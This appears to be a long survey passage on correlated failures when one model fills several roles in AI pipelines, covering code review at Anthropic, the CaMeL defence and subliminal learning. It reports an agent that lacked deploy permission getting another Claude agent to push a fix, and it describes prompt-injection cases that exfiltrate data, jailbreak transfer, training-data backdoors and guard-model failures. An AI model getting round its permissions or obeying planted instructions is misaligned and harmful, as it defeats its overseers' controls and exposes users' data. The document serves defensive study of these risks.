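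The pipeline itself added little to the best model, Gemini. When Gemini filled three roles, it answered three more exam questions and two more logic questions correctly than when it answered once. When it was the critic after GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse on both tests than it did alone, so the weaker models' answers seem to have misled it.

As in the handoff experiment, the effect of using a different model is hard to separate from the effect of using a worse one. Barrak's three models differed widely in ability, so the results provide little evidence about a critic that is different but equally capable.

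### Different models given the same bad input

Replacing a model leaves the input unchanged. In the follow-up study *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight model services to find the fault in corrupted tasks and supply an exact repair. In one condition all eight received the same corrupted version, and in the other each received a version drawn at random from the same set.

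The average failure rate hardly changed, from 59.2% with separate corruptions to 59.9% with a common one, but the share of tasks on which all eight models failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0% (from 77 to 117 of 1,677 tasks). An operator who looked only at each model's average would have missed this increase. Even with separate corruptions, the models failed together more often than chance would predict, since independent failures at these rates would hit all eight on at most 1.5% of tasks.

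The result is tentative because Zinner made this comparison after seeing the main results, and the study did not meet all its preset conditions for confirming its predictions. The share of tasks on which at least half the services failed fell from 69.7% to 69.0%.

In both tests, replacing one of the models reduced the similarity of their failures more than giving the models different sources did. Zinner had predicted the opposite in an earlier study. Each replacement changed the whole service, not only the vendor, so the tests do not identify which difference mattered. They do suggest that changing a source is not always more effective than changing a model.

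### The price of a second supplier

Many teams first add a second vendor to keep their product working during an outage. Pan (2026), in *Two Model Vendors, One Feature*, warns that this gives them a second opinion rather than a spare copy of the first model, because the two models may respond differently to the same prompt. The team therefore has to test both.

Using different models for different roles multiplies the combinations to test. Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, of which Barrak tested eight. If two vendors each update their model four times a year, the team has eight updates a year to test the pipeline against instead of four. Switching vendors during an outage can also remove the benefit of mixing models. If the worker normally runs on one vendor's model and the critic on another's, an outage at the first vendor may leave both roles running on the second vendor's model.

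A team can estimate the possible gain before combining models. Chen suggests running the candidate models on the same labelled tasks and counting those that all of them fail. If the best model is right on 92% of tasks and every model fails on 5%, no vote or router can add more than 3 percentage points on those tasks. The limit does not apply to a critic whose comments lead the worker to write a new answer. To evaluate a critic, the team has to run the whole pipeline twice, once with the new model as critic and once with another copy of the worker model in that role.

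## Claude reviewing code written by Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and does most of the reviewing too. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that people can no longer read every change line by line. Changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and Claude Code's separate repository is under similar pressure.

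The team wants most changes to need no more than one person, who can be the author, without more incidents or reverts. A revert undoes a change already merged into the shared code.

### One change from draft to release

Developers propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before it merges. Suppose Claude writes one that adds sales tax to invoices and, as in the earlier example, mistakenly rounds 12.5 cents to 12 instead of 13.

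Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which looks for suspicious patterns in code. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which Claude wrote it.

Once the pull request is open, required tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each bug they report. A separate review checks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review also block the merge. A classifier then rates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two.

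Changes to some files always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, these files include the code for billing and automatic updates and the files that configure the tests. The invoice change would therefore need a person's approval.

After approval, the system applies the change to the latest shared code and runs the checks again, because two changes that work separately can fail together. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and other users get it gradually. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch the feature off or revert the change.

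### What separates each layer from the author

| Layer | What makes it independent | How the rounding mistake could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second agent | New context | The code looks normal to the same model |
| Parallel bug search and security review | New contexts and instructions | No agent questions the rounding |
| Votes on reported bugs | New contexts and instructions | There is no report to vote on |
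| Tests, build and linter | External check | No test covers half cents, or the test expects the wrong total |
| Human approval | A person | The person does not know the tax rule |
| Gradual release and reverts | Ability to reverse the change | Nobody notices a missing cent |

Only the first three layers would change directly if Anthropic added a second model. A different model could also write some of the tests.

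Voting protects against false alarms. It cannot catch a bug that every agent overlooked, and it can discard a report of a real bug if most of the voters fail to recognise it.

Giving each agent different instructions can help by directing it to look for different problems. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, prefers several narrow reviewers to one general one, partly because "they do not share biases and blindspots". He gives no measurements to support this claim, which is probably too strong. A reviewer told to check calculations is more likely to examine the rounding than one looking for security holes, but it may still accept the wrong rounding rule.

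Some evidence supports separating the check from the work. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that a separate grader with a scoring guide raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in internal tests. Those tests involved generating structured files, and 10 points was the largest gain, so the usual benefit for code review could be smaller.

The author and the reviewers may also share instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude reads a file called CLAUDE.md both when writing code and when reviewing it. Another file, REVIEW.md, goes to the agents that look for bugs and to those that verify them. When Clinton's team discovers a new type of bug, it adds a rule to CLAUDE.md, so one correction improves both writing and reviewing. A wrong rule about rounding would also affect both.

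Anthropic limits the risk of correlated failures in its /ship command, which opens a pull request, has Claude review it, and fixes the problems that Claude considers valid. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the command does not commit changes to files that set rules, so a developer has to commit them separately.

### Tests that Claude writes for its own code

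Claude has to use judgment to write a test, even though running the test requires none. If Claude believes that 12.5 cents should be rounded to 12, it can write both the program and the test that way, and the test will pass even if the belief is wrong. Osmani warns that code can pass its unit tests, which check small parts of a program, even though the whole feature is broken. He recommends three other kinds of test.

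An end-to-end test follows a user's whole path through the program, such as from filling a cart to reaching the confirmation page. It would reveal that the payment form never loads, but would reveal the missing cent only if someone had written the correct total into the test.

A property test checks a rule that should always hold, such as "an account balance never becomes negative". Software generates thousands of inputs to try to break the rule. Osmani points out that these inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. The rule can still have that bias, however. For example, one common rule is that a fast version of a calculation must match a simple version. If Claude wrote both, they could contain the same rounding error, and the test would miss it.

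A differential test runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If people wrote the old program and it rounds correctly, the test will catch Claude's rounding mistake, but it won't catch a mistake that the old program also contains.

### When a person takes part

Human approvers are the least likely to share Claude's blind spots, but the risk rating determines whether most changes reach them. If the classifier misses the same danger as the Claude reviewers, a faulty change can merge without a person seeing it. The rule for billing code is safer in this respect because it depends on which files changed, not on how risky the change appears.

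Anthropic still uses people where they have special knowledge, and its *Running an AI-native engineering org* gives legal questions and security-sensitive code as examples. Simon Willison, in notes on a talk by the Claude Code team, reports that people still review critical changes manually.

Teams must also prevent agents from approving changes in a person's name. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends making people the owners of every part of the code, keeping those people's credentials away from agents, and cancelling an approval when someone adds new code.

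Permission limits can separate two agents that run on the same model, but a case at Anthropic shows how they can fail. Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits must account for its access to other agents.

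### What reverts can reveal

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the extra speed did not cause a large increase in obvious failures.

The number of reverts may still have risen. If the team reverted 2% of its 1,000 merged changes in June and 1.2% of 2,000 in September, for example, reverts would have risen from 20 to 24.

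The figures also do not show how much of the improvement came from the review process. Better models may have written better code, and smaller changes would be less likely to cause trouble. The revert count also leaves out faults that the team sometimes repairs with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. A crash is easy to notice, but a missing cent may go unreported for years, and a security hole may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it. If every reviewer misses an error and no user complains, the change counts as a success. Even when someone does notice the problem, a revert cannot recover leaked data.

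The same limitation applies to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that was later reverted did not rise.

Incident counts can give a less favourable picture. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Among the 22,000 developers covered, incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams adopted more AI, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose 31.3%. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up. These teams had many different review processes, so the figures don't contradict the Claude Code team's results.

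Testing reviewers on known bugs gives a more direct estimate of what they miss. Clinton says Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. These bugs had already escaped earlier checks, so they were probably harder to find than most.

According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and rejects any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that does not raise the test score. This should reduce known blind spots, but the team cannot write a test for an error that nobody has noticed.

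Reading a sample of approved changes can reveal such errors before they cause an incident. Clinton says people at Anthropic do this, concentrating on riskier changes, but he does not report how many mistakes they find.

### How often reviewers comment, and how often they are right

Anthropic began selling a version of its review system in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

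| Size of change | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

The low rate of incorrect findings suggests that the system raises few false alarms, though engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. That rate does not measure how many bugs the system misses. Small changes received more than one finding per 100 lines on average, and large ones fewer than 0.75. The system may miss more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine edits.

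At launch, Anthropic said humans still decided whether to approve a change, and the product's findings neither approved nor blocked a merge. By November it was testing an additional agent called Claude Approvals. Osmani says merge decisions still follow conditions that each team sets for its own code.

More review can also do harm. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) tested Claude's review system on code by Opus, one of the Claude models. On 15 tasks that Opus had already solved, the reviewer raised issues with eight solutions. Six of the eight comments asked for more tests, and two concerned possible errors. Another agent then acted on the comments and broke one of the solutions by changing more than the comment required.

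The Claude Code team has also had trouble with repeated reviews. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team disclosed that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, that the reviewer spent most of its effort on older code, and that the team still lacks one control. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the change.

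### The argument for a second model

*Claude Reviewing Claude* mainly criticizes the process for running every AI reviewer on Claude, which means all of them can share a blind spot. In paddo's own coding tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out an instruction that Claude Sonnet included in all 80 runs. These are selected examples of models writing code, so they do not show how often a second model would help as a reviewer.

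The evidence on code review comes from paddo's logs for 20 September to 27 October 2026. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a code change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

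Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs. Some of the bugs were in code that developers added after Claude's review. The post acknowledges these problems and calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark".

Another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Claude had reviewed the changes at medium effort, and Anthropic's documentation says that higher settings cover more. Claude also confirmed the bugs after another model pointed them out, so it could evidently recognise them. But if Claude had a blind spot, it could reject a real bug when asked to confirm it, and the bug would then appear in the logs as a false alarm.

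A fair comparison would give the same unchanged code to Claude again and to another model, with equal budgets, and use tests or people to decide which findings were real. Suppose the other model found serious bugs in 25 of 50 changes, and a second Claude review found them in 18. Most of the benefit would then come from reviewing the code a second time, and switching models would account for the other seven changes. The test should also include two reviews by the other model, in case it is the better reviewer.

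Song's experiment with planted errors in code and other documents used a similar design but left that last possibility open. Khullar and colleagues found that a different model rated bug fixes no more accurately than the same model in a fresh context. A second model can also make the same mistake as the first. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, coding agents from several vendors used the same wrong circle.

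Some people who argue for a second model have a commercial interest in it. *AI monocultures* (Friedman, 2026) presents reliance on similar models as a neglected problem in code review, and Friedman heads Qodo, which sells code-review tools. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives developers similar advice, but recommends running cheap automated checks first and requiring evidence for every finding. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it charges an average of $15 to $25 per review by Claude.

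Anthropic could use its past incidents to compare a second Claude review with a review by another company's model. Bugs that Claude had already missed would give the other model an advantage, so Anthropic would also need to plant bugs or use some from before Claude began reviewing its code.

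## Hostile text that reaches every role, and the CaMeL design

The missing cent in the invoice example was an accident, but an attacker can look for a weakness like that and trigger it on purpose.

Agents that handle email, web pages or shared files read text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in that text, and the model treats it as if it came from the user. The agent may then pay the wrong account or send a private file to an outsider.

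### Why an attacker differs from chance

If a worker and a critic each mishandle one document in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will mishandle the same document about one time in a million. But an attacker who can experiment with the worker's model keeps trying documents until one misleads it, then sends only that one. If that document misleads the worker every time and a critic on the same model half the time, the attack succeeds half the time, however reliable both are on ordinary documents.

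In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the rate of accidental joint failure is an average over the inputs that occur in practice. An attacker looks for the input on which both components are most likely to fail. Tests on ordinary inputs estimate the average but provide little information about that worst case.

When both components run on one model, an input that misleads the first is a good candidate for misleading the second, so an attacker may need to search only once. That input may still fail on the second component, because the roles have different prompts and see different text. In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) tested pipelines in which one model was planner, executor and critic. The critic almost always passed altered plans with some models but flagged many with others.

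### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack transfers if someone develops it on one model and it also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool several separately trained image recognition networks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that text developed on open language models could also get past the safety training of commercial ones.

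*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures, which come from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Only 44 of these had originally succeeded against Opus, and they worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have raised the transfer rates.

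Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked against, though repeats on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. The same text therefore doesn't always compromise two copies of one model, even in the same role. But for Opus, a repeat rate of 50% is still a hundred times the success rate of an average attempt.

Automatically generated attacks seem to transfer less widely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) developed such attacks on Qwen3-4B, where they worked 61% or 48% of the time, depending on the type. They worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, and only 2% or 8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A critic from another family would have resisted most of these attacks.

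Similarity in the models' internal representations may partly explain this pattern. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared how models internally represent harmful requests and how often jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse, transferred between them. Within a family, attacks transferred more often between models with more similar representations (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was negative (−0.34), so this measure would not help a builder choose a safer second model from another family.

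The researchers then trained models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. For Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of attacks developed on other models from 36% to 1.1%. The training was less effective against some attacks that the researchers developed directly on the retrained models.

### Weaknesses inherited from a common base

Developers often fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Products with different names and makers can therefore share a base model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that fine-tuned models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks developed on their own base model than to those developed on unrelated models.

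The same concern applies to guard models, which developers train to recognise harmful or hostile text. Many are fine-tuned chat models, so a guard can share a base with the agent it protects. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), two of ten guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Young links this to the chat models they were built on.

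Young also found that guards did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The most accurate one, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91% of prompts from public collections but on only 34% of 145 new ones. These were mostly harmful requests from users, so the figures don't directly measure how well the guards detect prompt injection.

Someone who can add text to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a larger training set gives little protection. It did not test whether these backdoors survive later safety training.

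*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted faults through later training. One set of tests poisoned 0.1% of the training data. The trigger set off the planted behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model 1.1% of the time after initial training, 16.2% after the first round of further training and 12.5% after the last. In the smallest model, the rate never rose above 3.4%. Without the trigger, the behaviour almost never appeared.

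Every role in a same-model pipeline would carry such a fault. Ordinary tests of the worker and the critic would not reveal it, and neither would measuring how often they fail together. Its effect on a role also depends on whether the trigger reaches that role.

### One request through CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL, a design that controls which text each role receives. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal. A planner model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. A reader model receives untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program the planner writes and allows or blocks each action.

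*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a group's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. The planner receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has the reader extract Bob's address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
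2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted. The planner never sees them.
3. The reader receives the messages and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as untrusted too, because it came from the messages.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a rule written in code. The policy checks the tool, the recipient and the text, along with their labels, and allows or blocks the action.

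Suppose one of the messages contains a hostile instruction to forward private files. The instruction may mislead the reader, but the reader cannot forward anything, and no line of the program does so. The attacker also cannot change the text of Bob's message, because that text came from the user's request.

The attacker may still get the reader to return the wrong address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical account of this kind of protection, works through a similar case in which the recipient is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the email tool, so a policy could block the message. But Bob's real address also comes from the messages, so blocking every untrusted recipient would also block the legitimate request.

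Labels also record who may read each piece of data, so a policy can stop the agent from sending a private document to someone without access to it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. This check can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the check returns an example of the violation, and the planner tries again.

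The planner and the reader can be the same model, even though they may have identical weaknesses, because hostile text reaches only the copy without tools. A reader from another vendor might return a wrong address more or less often, but neither reader could add a payment to the program. The same separation should limit the damage from a backdoor triggered by the messages, but not from one triggered by the user's own request.

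### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most evaluations use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, messaging, banking and travel, with hostile instructions placed in the data that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but find a larger drop in tasks completed.

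In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small, using the same model as planner and reader. They compared it with three other defences in which the model writes rules or plans that code then enforces, and with their own design, CapLite.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
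|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Graph of planned actions | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Planned actions and limits on them | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Plan, but not permissions | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

With CaMeL, 0.14% of attacks succeeded, and 17 of the 20 successes were on one small model. But agents using CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, partly because small models often wrote programs that would not run. The worst model did this in 68% of runs.

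The results for Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT show that enforcing rules in code is not enough if the agent's own model determines what the rules allow. When the model writes a permission that is too broad, the code lets the attack through. Larger models did not solve this. With Progent, the attack rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. A mistake in a CaMeL program more often makes the task fail.

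CapLite takes its permissions from fixed rules about the tools. It allows an action only if the recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. Bob's address appears only in the messages, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it. The researchers excluded 20 cases per model in which the attacker only wanted to add a sentence to the agent's answer, because CapLite does not defend against such attacks.

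CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each involved several agents. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of these failures occurred because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when an email turns out to need one. CaMeL is particularly unsuited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because it prevents the agent from following instructions found in emails.

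CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

### Where hostile text can still get through

Protecting each agent in a pipeline separately does not protect the pipeline. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent delegated work to a database agent and a messaging agent. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and GPT-5.2 filled every role. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants.

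A hostile instruction in the database did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator's program put the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider.

The researchers pass data between agents separately from instructions, so the next planner never sees the data. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never in 4,745 runs with the new method. On the maintenance tasks, the method lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

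The interpreter can also fail to track where a value came from. Suppose a program marks a request as "not urgent" and changes this only if an email says it is urgent. If the email doesn't say so, the value may stay labelled as trusted, even though the email's contents determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this flaw.

Another problem arises when a program has several branches and untrusted data determines which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but misleading content on the screen could steer the agent into the wrong branch. Policies help less here than with email, because a click has no fixed meaning that code can check.

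This adaptation also made the system complete fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the protected system completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

### What a different guard model can add

A guard model can look for problems that CaMeL's code allows, such as a suspicious address or a misleading summary. It can also let the system complete many more tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested both approaches on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove hostile text, reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% and completed 90% of tasks.

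On these figures, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that can do little damage. But every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests there were only about 40 test cases, so the difference in security may be between one successful attack and three.

How much a guard helps also depends on the agent. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that rewording retrieved text before the agent read it worked better than a separate guard, Llama Guard 4, though the guard's results came from only 45 cases per condition. The paper warns that a defence that halves successful attacks on Claude Haiku may do nothing for Llama 3.1 8B.

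A guard built on a different base model avoids some inherited weaknesses, but it helps less when attacks transfer between models. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on the most robust. If guards follow the same pattern, a robust guard could protect a weak agent, but a weak guard would add little protection to a robust agent. However, the competition tested agents, and a model may be better at spotting attacks when it has no other task.

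An attacker can also try more than once. If a guard stops half of the attacks that work on the agent, and each decision is independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten such attacks gets through. But if a program has no line that sends money, repeated attempts will not make it send any.

Foerster and colleagues tested a second model, GPT-5, as an additional check on their computer agent. GPT-5 compared the screen with the action that the agent's own model proposed. An attack on the agent's model also got past GPT-5, even with settings that caused many false alarms. The check raised token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

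## A shop managed and run by copies of Claude

People can also talk an agent into a bad decision openly, without the hidden instruction used in a prompt injection. Anthropic's employees did this for months at a small shop in their San Francisco office, mostly by asking for discounts.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent called Claudius ran the shop, while people delivered the goods. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell things like tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools, and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius.

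### What the manager approved

Claudius dealt with customers, found suppliers and set prices. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius reported back in a Slack channel, where the two also discussed strategy. In one message, Cash said that every financial decision needed its approval and ruled out margins below 50%. Anthropic hoped that a manager would stop Claudius from giving discounts indiscriminately and handing out too many free items.

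After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one lost the shop the item's full price. Tracking only discounts and free items would have made the manager look effective.

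The approval rate of about 89% is not an error rate, because some customers probably deserved their refunds. Anthropic does not report how many did.

In another case, both agents backed an illegal plan. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. This may be a case of shared difficulty, since the law is obscure and a manager running on a different model might have missed it too.

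The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from business into talk of "eternal transcendence", and neither brought the conversation back to the shop.

### What improved the results

The shop recovered, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic quotes. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything. Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so it needed a person to buy stock.

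These changes gave Claudius facts or limited what it could do, without relying on a second opinion from the same model. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise, often at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than Cash partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius also didn't have to catch Claudius's mistakes to be useful.

Anthropic concludes that the manager, Cash, was little help and may have been a hindrance. It says Cash had many of the same deficiencies and blind spots as Claudius, which "makes sense" because they were the same underlying model. This explanation is plausible, but the shop was not a controlled experiment. The model, instructions and tools all changed during the second phase, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic did not report trying a manager that ran on another company's model.

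Cash's instructions may also have been at fault. Anthropic later used firmer prompts to fix some of the problems, including the all-night conversations, and better prompts also reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. If Claudius described a customer's complaint sympathetically, a manager running on another model might have approved the refund too.

### A disposition that every role shares

The rounding habit in the sales-tax example causes errors only on certain inputs. A disposition is a more general tendency, such as agreeing with people, that can influence almost any decision. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, so that they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius would be too ready to request refunds for customers, and Cash would be too ready to grant them.

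If a model picks up an unwanted aim in training, every role in a same-model pipeline would also have it, as with a planted backdoor or a judge's preference for its own answers. A role prompt can partly counteract a disposition, and Cash's refusals suggest that being the manager made some difference. But the builder cannot tell from the prompt how much of the disposition remains.

Giving one of the roles to a newly trained model may reduce correlated failures, depending partly on where that model's training data came from.

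### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in its prompt that it loves owls, and had it produce unrelated data such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often picked up the trait, mainly when it started from the same base model as the teacher.

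Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the test on three small open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, because OpenAI has since withdrawn the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 that passed the filter. They trained a control student on numbers from a model with no special prompt, then asked both students about their favourites.

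In one of the largest effects, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers when the teacher's prompt expressed a love of him, compared with 0.06% for the control. Inspecting the numbers would have done little to reveal the teacher's preference, since a simple classifier trained to separate a teacher's numbers from the control numbers had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

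But the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored, including when that animal was the elephant, dog or tiger.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why the base model matters. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for cats.

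The same preference corresponds to different shifts in different models. Applying Qwen's shift to Qwen made it better at predicting Qwen's numbers, but applying OLMo's shift to OLMo made it worse at predicting them. Training on such data would therefore do little to teach the preference to a student from another family.

Ordinary language may carry traits more widely than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which natural-language data passed a trait between models with different architectures. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found that traits could pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Of five animal preferences, two passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all, but the paper did not test transfer between different models. The effect can also reach images: in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues,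 2026), an image generator drew a student model's favourite animal more often when the student interpreted the prompts.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models to future work.

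The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then measured how often the students' answers mentioned wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
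|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% |
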